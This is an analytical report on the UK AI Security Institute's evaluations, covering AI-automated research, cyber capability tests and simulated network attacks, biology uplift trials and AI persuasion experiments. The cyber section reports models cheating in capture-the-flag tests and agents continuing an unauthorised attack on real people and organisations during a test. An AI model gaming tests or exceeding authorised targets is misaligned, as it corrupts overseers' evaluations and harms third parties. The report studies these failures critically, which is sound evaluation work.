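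METR's estimate is the best check on the company figures so far, because it rests partly on Epoch's public index of model capabilities. METR also thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration, which is harder to establish because more computing power or staff could also raise the index. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, took the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away if the trend continued. METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted some of the material on this point, so even the independent assessment depended on what the company was willing to release.

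AISI's directors said they were "highly uncertain" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to control them, in a passage that the Prime Minister read to a parliamentary committee. Inc. Russia reported that shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors also acknowledged that many of the statistics were based on the developers' own estimates.

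That last doubt is the most serious for a government body. A company seeking investors may want its research to look highly automated, the kind of commercial interest the Government Office for Science warned about in 2023. A company worried about regulation may want its research to look less automated. Because AISI doesn't know the direction of the bias, it can't simply correct for it.

More access to models wouldn't solve this. AISI's own simplified tests of AI research measure what a model can do, but only a company's internal records can show how much work its staff delegate to AI. AISI's access to models is also uncertain. In September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. In the reply LBC quoted, a Cabinet Office spokesperson did not deny the report but said that AISI continued to work closely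 with companies, including Anthropic, and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

AISI's own work gives some support to the directors' statement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", since its experts have defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. The warning's suggestion that progress could speed up in 2027 depends much more on the company figures, with METR's estimate as partial support.

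The directors' concern about partial automation is that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes that slip through could affect the next generation of models. Judging whether companies have reached that point requires their own data, but the argument doesn't need a precise figure. If Claude led 15% of Anthropic's research instead of 26%, the company would face the same problem a little later.

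## Cyber tests: task length, doubling times and simulated networks

AISI has tested models' cyber skills itself since 2023, so it depends far less on companies' figures in this area. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it began by questioning models in a chat. It then set them capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Later it built simulated company networks for models to attack. As models improved, AISI had to keep replacing its tests with harder ones, which makes it difficult to track progress on a single scale.

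### Four levels of difficulty

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Who could do the task |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with some technical background but little or no knowledge of security, such as a data analyst |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years of professional experience in security |
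| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years of experience, or a specialist in one part of the field |
| Expert | Someone with at least 10 years of experience and deep knowledge of several parts of the field |

The range for apprentices comes from the report's glossary. In the summary, AISI instead defines that level as less than one year of experience, which makes the models' apprentice-level results look less impressive.

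In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By late 2025, the best models averaged 50%. That average could mean that a model solves half the tasks every time, or every task half the time. The difference matters to network defenders because an attacker can let a model retry a task. With five attempts at each task, the first kind of model would still solve only half of them, while the second would solve about 97% if its attempts were independent.

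The first model to complete any expert-level task appeared in 2025, though one success on one task would have been enough to meet that description. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. About a year earlier, no model could complete them. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and expert tasks, against 2.5 million on the two easier levels. Comparing a model's scores across levels is therefore risky, because a model that failed an apprentice task might have solved it with the higher token limit.

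Scores also depend on the scaffold. After the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving one, it needed about 13% of the usual tokens to reach the same success rate, so an attacker could make seven attempts with the tokens usually needed for one. It isn't entirely clear which tasks AISI used to measure the accompanying gain of nearly 10 percentage points. The main text refers to the "development set", but according to the chart's caption, staff refined the scaffold on a separate set of development tasks. If they tuned it on the tasks used for scoring, some of the gain might disappear on new ones.

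### How to calculate a time horizon

The four levels show roughly how skilled a model is, but they don't give a single number to track over time. AISI uses the time horizon for that, measured with a method it took from METR.

Analysts first estimate how long a human expert would need for each task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI timed people on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The model then attempts every task several times, which gives a success rate for each one. Analysts fit a logistic curve to these results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.

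The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so that going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 5 hours to 10. One way to write it is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

*P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time an expert would need, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of *k*.

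To find the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8. Then (*t*/*h*)ᵏ has to equal ¼, which means that *t* is *h* divided by 4 to the power of 1/*k*. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a *k* of 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The same model would succeed at a four-hour task 20% of the time. With other values of *k*, the gap between the two horizons changes a lot:

| Steepness (*k*) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
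|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 minutes | just under 4 minutes |
| 1 | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

AISI's published figures are close to the middle row. The Trends Report gives a 50% horizon of over an hour by mid-2025, and AISI's May post estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may describe different models and AISI may have changed its task timings in between. Still, AI's time horizon on cyber tasks could correctly be reported as about an hour or about a quarter of an hour, depending on the success rate used.

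A time horizon also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises that cover some of the skills an attacker needs. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that take people a long time, so two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

Mistakes in the human timings affect the horizon more than its growth rate. If every estimate were double the true time, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that get larger with task length do change the doubling time. Suppose models appear to progress from 10-minute tasks to 10-hour ones, a 60-fold increase. If the long tasks really take an expert only five hours, the increase is 30-fold, and the true doubling time is about 20% longer than the calculated one. This is a real possibility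 for AISI, which had only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

### Doubling times from 2025 to 2026

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", meaning that the length was doubling at least that fast. In the summary, AISI wrote only that the length was doubling "roughly every eight months", which readers would naturally take as a best guess.

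AISI doesn't explain in the report why eight months is an upper bound. One reason may be that it plotted later versions of some early models at the original release dates, which makes those models look better than they were and later progress look slower.

The next estimate was much shorter. In February 2026, according to AISI, its staff calculated internally that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. They published this in May. The difference between 8 and 4.7 may not sound like much, but it compounds:

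| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 58 times |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an estimated 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Two years of growth at the slower rate would raise that to about two hours, or to about nine hours if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months.

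AISI described the change in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration. Progress probably did speed up, but not necessarily between November 2025, the date of the first estimate, and February 2026. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, including the slower years before them would give a longer doubling time, even if the pace did not change between November and February.

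AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both 50% and 80% success, so the switch between those levels doesn't explain the difference. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, so *k* presumably hadn't changed much either.

The 4.7-month doubling time is based on a small number of models. When AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is reassuring, but the table shows that even this range corresponds to growth of 28 to 58 times in two years. The range also excludes uncertainty from human timings and from the choice of late 2024 as a starting point.

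AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, again at 80% success and since late 2024. The two sets of tasks give nearly the same result, which is good evidence that the growth isn't specific to AISI's tasks. The results aren't fully independent, because both organisations use the same method and test models from many of the same companies, and METR's set includes some cyber tasks.

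By the time AISI published the February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had performed well above both the 8-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI thought the gains were not limited to a single family of models, which is evidence against their coming from a technique that only one company had found. Because the two models appeared within weeks of each other, their results can show only that performance rose. Establishing a new rate of growth would also require results from later models.

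### Why the measure stopped working

AISI couldn't tell how far above the trend the two models were, because they could complete nearly all of the test's tasks. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. AISI reported that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth on every attempt.

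Testers can't find the length at which a model starts to fail without tasks that it fails. If they have none, the fitted curve depends almost entirely on assumptions. Suppose a model succeeds at 12-hour tasks 99% of the time. By the formula above, its 80% horizon is about 300 hours if *k* is 1 and about 60 hours if *k* is 2. The tests also can't establish that the rate is 99%. A model with a 95% success rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of succeeding in 30 independent attempts in a row, and with a *k* of 1 its 80% horizon would be 57 hours. AISI's chart therefore has very large upper error bars for the two models, and a precise figure for either would mean little.

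AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old results with new ones, and acknowledged that this understates what the newest models can do. The limit also kept time horizons measurable for a while, because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate one. But a horizon measured under the limit partly reflects how efficiently a model uses its tokens. An attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million, and AISI allowed up to 100 million in its simulated networks.

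The limit probably also makes growth look slower, because recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. This fits AISI's later finding that changing the limit affects how fast frontier models appear to improve.

Adding longer tasks would keep the test useful only a little longer. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, raising the longest task from 12 hours to 24 would add 4.7 months. AISI would also have to pay several experts to work on each new task for about three days each to get a baseline.

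### Cheating in the tests

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The design of capture-the-flag tasks makes cheating hard to rule out. If an automatic scorer checks only whether the model produced the flag, a model that gets it through a flaw in the test receives the same credit as one that solves the problem.

There is no perfect way to correct the scores afterwards. Suppose a model produces the flag in 60 of 100 attempts, and testers discover that it cheated in 10 of those 60. Counting the 10 as successes gives 60%. Counting them as failures gives 50%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving them out gives 50 successes in 90 attempts, or 56%, which is too high if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve.

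The choice could also affect the doubling time. If models cheat more on long tasks, where an honest solution is harder, their time horizons will be too long. If newer models also cheat more than older ones, the trend will be too steep. If all models cheated equally often on all tasks, cheating would distort the trend much less, though the scores would still be too high.

Officials assessing how dangerous a model is shouldn't simply ignore the attempts in which it cheated, because finding an unintended way around a test is close to the skill a cyber test is supposed to measure. But cheating is a different finding from the one in the score, and testers have to read the record of what the model did to tell the two apart. An agent's record can be very long, so AISI later released a tool called Transect to help testers read it.

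AISI also had a more serious problem with its cyber tests when, during what it called a routine evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident and published an update on the security of its testing environment on 1 October, followed on 23 October by an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had continued an attack that nobody had authorised. Tests of hacking skills need realistic targets, and the incident shows one of the harms that can result when the boundary around a target is wrong.

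### Attacks with many steps

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many machines. The AI Security Institute uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can link these steps together. The Trends Report gives results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the three but rarely the other two. The chart shows results for each flag separately, so it doesn't show whether any model could have gone from one to the next unaided.

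By March 2026 AISI had tested seven models on two new simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In both, the attacker starts already inside the network. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and its attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The Cooling Tower attack has seven steps and ends in an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

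These are AISI's published results for completing a whole range, including the later Zero Energy:

| Range | Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | none |
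| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, and AISI reported an average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not many more than Opus 4.6. Its lead came mostly from the three attempts in which it got past the difficult part and finished.

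As with self-replication, small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98% of the time to finish 60%. The effect is milder in practice because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them.

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, compared with three of 10 for the first version. This alone is weak evidence of an improvement, because two equally good models with nine successes in 20 attempts between them would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI pointed out that a company can make a model noticeably more capable without releasing a new one, so a test result applies only to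 the version tested.

The first version's failure on Cooling Tower also provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because that version got stuck in the office network that comes before the industrial part.

AISI cautioned that the two ranges had no security staff, few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It had also planted weaknesses in both for the models to find. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had been given access. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

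### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research, with separate areas for office work, system management and research. The aim of the test was to gain administrative control of the research area. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

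The earlier ranges had a planted route to the target, but AISI did not plant one in this range. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing a secondary source, reported that the NCSC's review had not found a complete route either. A model could therefore fail because no route existed, and a success meant that it had found one the designers had missed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

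OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished. A technical fault unrelated to the model cut a twelfth run short, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck can't explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

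News reports gave different figures for how long the attack took. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, used the shortest time in the headline. The Jakarta Post also wrote that the model had needed just over five hours, without adding that this was its best run. Help Net Security took the medians from AISI's technical report, and Engadget gave both:

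| Run | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5 hours 18 minutes | about $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The figures are consistent with one another. All three runs cost roughly $9 to $11 an hour, so the cheapest was cheap because it was short. The median is the better guide to what an attacker could expect, and it is almost three times the figure in the headlines. Even so, $168 is very little for a successful attack on a well-protected network. (The prices are those OpenAI charges the public, and they leave out the cost of getting a model without safeguards and of getting into the network.)

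The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. An evaluation with that limit would almost certainly have recorded a failure. According to AISI's technical report, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is consistent with greater skill, but a range with a planted route also gives a model less reason to do original research.

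Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended. The models should have had to break into external machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI described this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise". In the next version, it plans to test models from both outside and inside the network.

The mistake matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attack also begins inside the network. Zero Energy still had stronger protection and no planted route, so the November 2026 models had clearly gone beyond what Mythos Preview showed in April. But the result does not indicate whether they could have broken in from outside.

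Other conditions favoured the models. AISI tested versions without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond to suspicious activity. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

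The test was in some ways harder than a real attack might be, because the models had no human help or internet access. AISI also thought that a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results. For these reasons it called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do in this simulation, but not for attacks on real companies, or even for the test AISI had meant to run, because the router gave the models a head start.

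The Jakarta Post also quoted AISI as saying there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow. The ranges support the claim that progress was fast over those months. They can't be used to calculate a new doubling time, because AISI has used only a few of them and they differ in much more than length. Both successful models also come from the same company.

The largest open question is whether a model could avoid being detected. In April AISI planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but Zero Energy had neither. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A team watching this network would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical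 attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, and just over five hours to notice the fastest.

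## Studies with human participants

In most of AISI's tests, the model works alone. This suits a cyber range, where an attacker could hand over the whole task, but it suits biology less well because a person has to do the experiment. The model's score doesn't show how much it would help a novice. Even a model that outscores experts might help little if the novice can't spot its mistakes, or a lot if the novice would otherwise have got stuck early on.

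An uplift study directly measures the difference AI makes. Researchers give one group an AI model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and compare the results. In a randomised trial, they assign participants to the groups at random. Both groups should then have a similar mix of skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. AISI uses similar methods in what it calls human-impact studies, which examine how AI affects its users, for example by changing their opinions.

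### Writing a protocol

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report gives numbers for one uplift result, from a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery (recreating a virus from scratch). Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose 20 out of 100 people with only the internet write a feasible protocol and 80 don't. Their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which means 1.175 successes for every failure, or about 54 successes in 100 attempts. The chance has gone from 20% to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The same odds figure can describe very different changes:

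| Success with the internet only | Success with 4.7 times the odds | Increase in the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 times |

AISI didn't publish the success rates, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the actual rates. In the first row, nearly every novice still fails, while in the fourth, half could already do the task without AI. AISI also didn't give the number of participants or name the models.

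Transformer reported that AI made people "almost five times more likely" to produce a feasible protocol, which would be about right only if hardly anyone succeeded without AI. It also said that AISI had tested this in a real laboratory. AISI did test some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its marking scheme, but the figure of 4.7 is based on what people wrote.

### Doing the experiment

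AISI's claim about practical work is much vaguer. It wrote that novices in its own studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (lab work with real cells and chemicals) with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate, number of participants or result for people without AI. The first statement would be true even if only one novice had succeeded. The second could simply mean that more motivated people both asked more questions and worked harder.

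The best public evidence on this comes from a trial that AISI didn't run. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who marked the samples didn't know which group they came from.

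The main outcome was whether participants completed all three tasks that model the core of making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

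The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, they estimated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect, though the trial does count against a very large effect.

The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after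 seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by the organisation that ran the trial, gives the figure as 16 of 17. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who gets stuck at the second step of a task also misses the later ones, so one group's early lead carries through to the later counts.

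### Can both results be right?

If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the three core tasks by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people with AI would have finished. Only four did, so an effect of that size on practical work is hard to reconcile with the trial. The bottom of AISI's interval, 2.8, can be reconciled with it. At that value, about 13 people would have finished, which is 2.5 times the internet group's rate and just inside the range that Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out.

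But the two results don't have to match, because an experiment needs more than a feasible protocol. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a usable protocol from 20% to 54%, and only one in ten of those novices has the hands-on skill to carry it out. Then 2% succeed without AI and 5.4% with it. In groups of 77, that is one or two people without AI and about four with it. AI would have helped a great deal with writing the protocol, but a trial of this size would probably miss the effect on the final result.

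The laboratory results fit this explanation. AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but it often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but they ordered the right ones at about the same rate as participants without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

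Hong and colleagues also looked for the pattern AISI had reported, that heavier users of AI do better. They could check this only for growing cells, because no other task had enough successes, and they found no clear relationship. Their estimate leaned towards a benefit but was too imprecise to confirm or contradict AISI's result.

Work done entirely on a computer gives results closer to those of AISI's protocol study. Zhang (2026) concluded in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models substantially improved novices' performance on biology tasks that used to require training.

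The laboratory trial has two other limits that matter for policy. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and the researchers consulted it on the design, but it had no authority over the trial. Blind marking and a main outcome registered in advance make it difficult for a funder to influence the result. The trial's age is a more serious limit, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and novices may also have become better at using models since. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

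AISI's laboratory studies could help settle the matter, and the Trends Report said AISI aimed to release more of their results. As of late October 2026, UK AISI's list of posts contained nothing on them. Meanwhile, it had extended the approach to other subjects. In February it reported on a pilot study of productivity in common workplace tasks. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, it also commissioned a randomised trial of cyber-attack skills among less skilled attackers, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. That trial addresses a gap left by the cyber ranges, which measure what a model can do unaided but not how much it helps a beginner.

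### Changing people's minds

AI's effect on opinions is easier to study than its effect on laboratory work, because talking to a chatbot in an online survey is fairly close to talking to one in everyday life. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Several of the researchers worked at AISI, and *Science* published the study on 4 December 2025.

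Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues. The effect is the difference between the average final rating in this group and in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across all conditions. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides, since everyone might have moved a little or a few people a long way.

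A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about 1.6 points. The clearest evidence comes from open models that the researchers had given identical post-training (further training after the initial training on text), where the gain was 1.8 points. Among models post-trained by their own developers, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so the researchers found no reliable link. AISI's Trends Report nevertheless says that persuasiveness increased with scale "in both cases", which overstates the result for models post-trained by their developers.

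Post-training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This took a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A government that watches only the largest models would miss this, because someone with modest resources could do the same. (Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than one point.)

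Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Telling them simply to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling them to concentrate on information raised it to 10.6. The information instruction also made them less reliable, with 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people, since telling one model to make things up produced more of them and no clear gain in persuasion. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

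The Trends Report is also misleading about accuracy. AISI named model scale as one of the factors that make models less accurate, but among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate, as AISI acknowledges in its chart caption. Accuracy varied widely among companies' models. It fell mainly because of prompts and post-training that made models more persuasive.

### AI against human persuaders

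An overlapping team released a preprint in June 2026 and later revised it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had good reasons to do well, including cash prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten policy issues themselves. Effects are in points on the same 0–100 scale, compared with people who chatted about something non-political:

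| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, though this could be due to chance, and the AI still did better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

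AI's advantage therefore seems to depend largely on text, where one side can present a page of claims at once. It might be smaller in a spoken conversation, which the team didn't test. The participants were also poor at spotting bad information. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues described AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and at the top of that range AI would be less than twice as effective. The difference of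 14.7 pence between AI and canvassers is more dependable. The donations were also small and came from money people had only just earned, and persuading someone to set up a monthly payment may be much harder.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the preprint, the team recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

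An effect of 1.9 points from a single conversation of about 14 minutes is still remarkable. But these participants were paid to take part, whereas a campaign would have to persuade people to sit through such a conversation, perhaps shortly before the vote. The experiments measure how persuasive AI can be once somebody is listening, not how many votes it could change.

### Voters looking for information

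In those experiments, researchers instructed the models to persuade, but people who ask a chatbot about politics usually just want information. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, with a representative survey of 2,499 people in the UK and two randomised trials. Most of the team worked at AISI, and one member at Anthropic.

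In the survey, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election-related topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI calculated this was equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The two figures imply that about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots for any purpose.

The survey relies on respondents' memories and on what they counted as an election topic. People who asked where to vote might have said yes, as might those who asked which party to vote for. Records of actual conversations show more about users' purposes. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations. Its broad definition of politics included dealing with public services, and much of this use had nothing to do with choosing a candidate.

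In the trials, the researchers had people look into political issues either with an AI model or by searching the internet themselves. Both methods made people believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same degree. This is reassuring about ordinary use, and it doesn't contradict the persuasion studies, because a model answering a question hasn't been instructed to win an argument. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone has set up to favour one side. Such a chatbot could also mislead people using only true statements, which a test of factual knowledge wouldn't detect.

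*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, AISI's blog post about the study, said there had been little evidence on whether the fears were justified. The Trends Report added that other studies had found that AI did increase belief in misinformation, and called the question open.

### Emotional use

AISI also surveyed 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK census, about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. It found that 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The summary of the Trends Report describes the 33% as "over a third of UK citizens", which is correct only if the unrounded figure was above a third.

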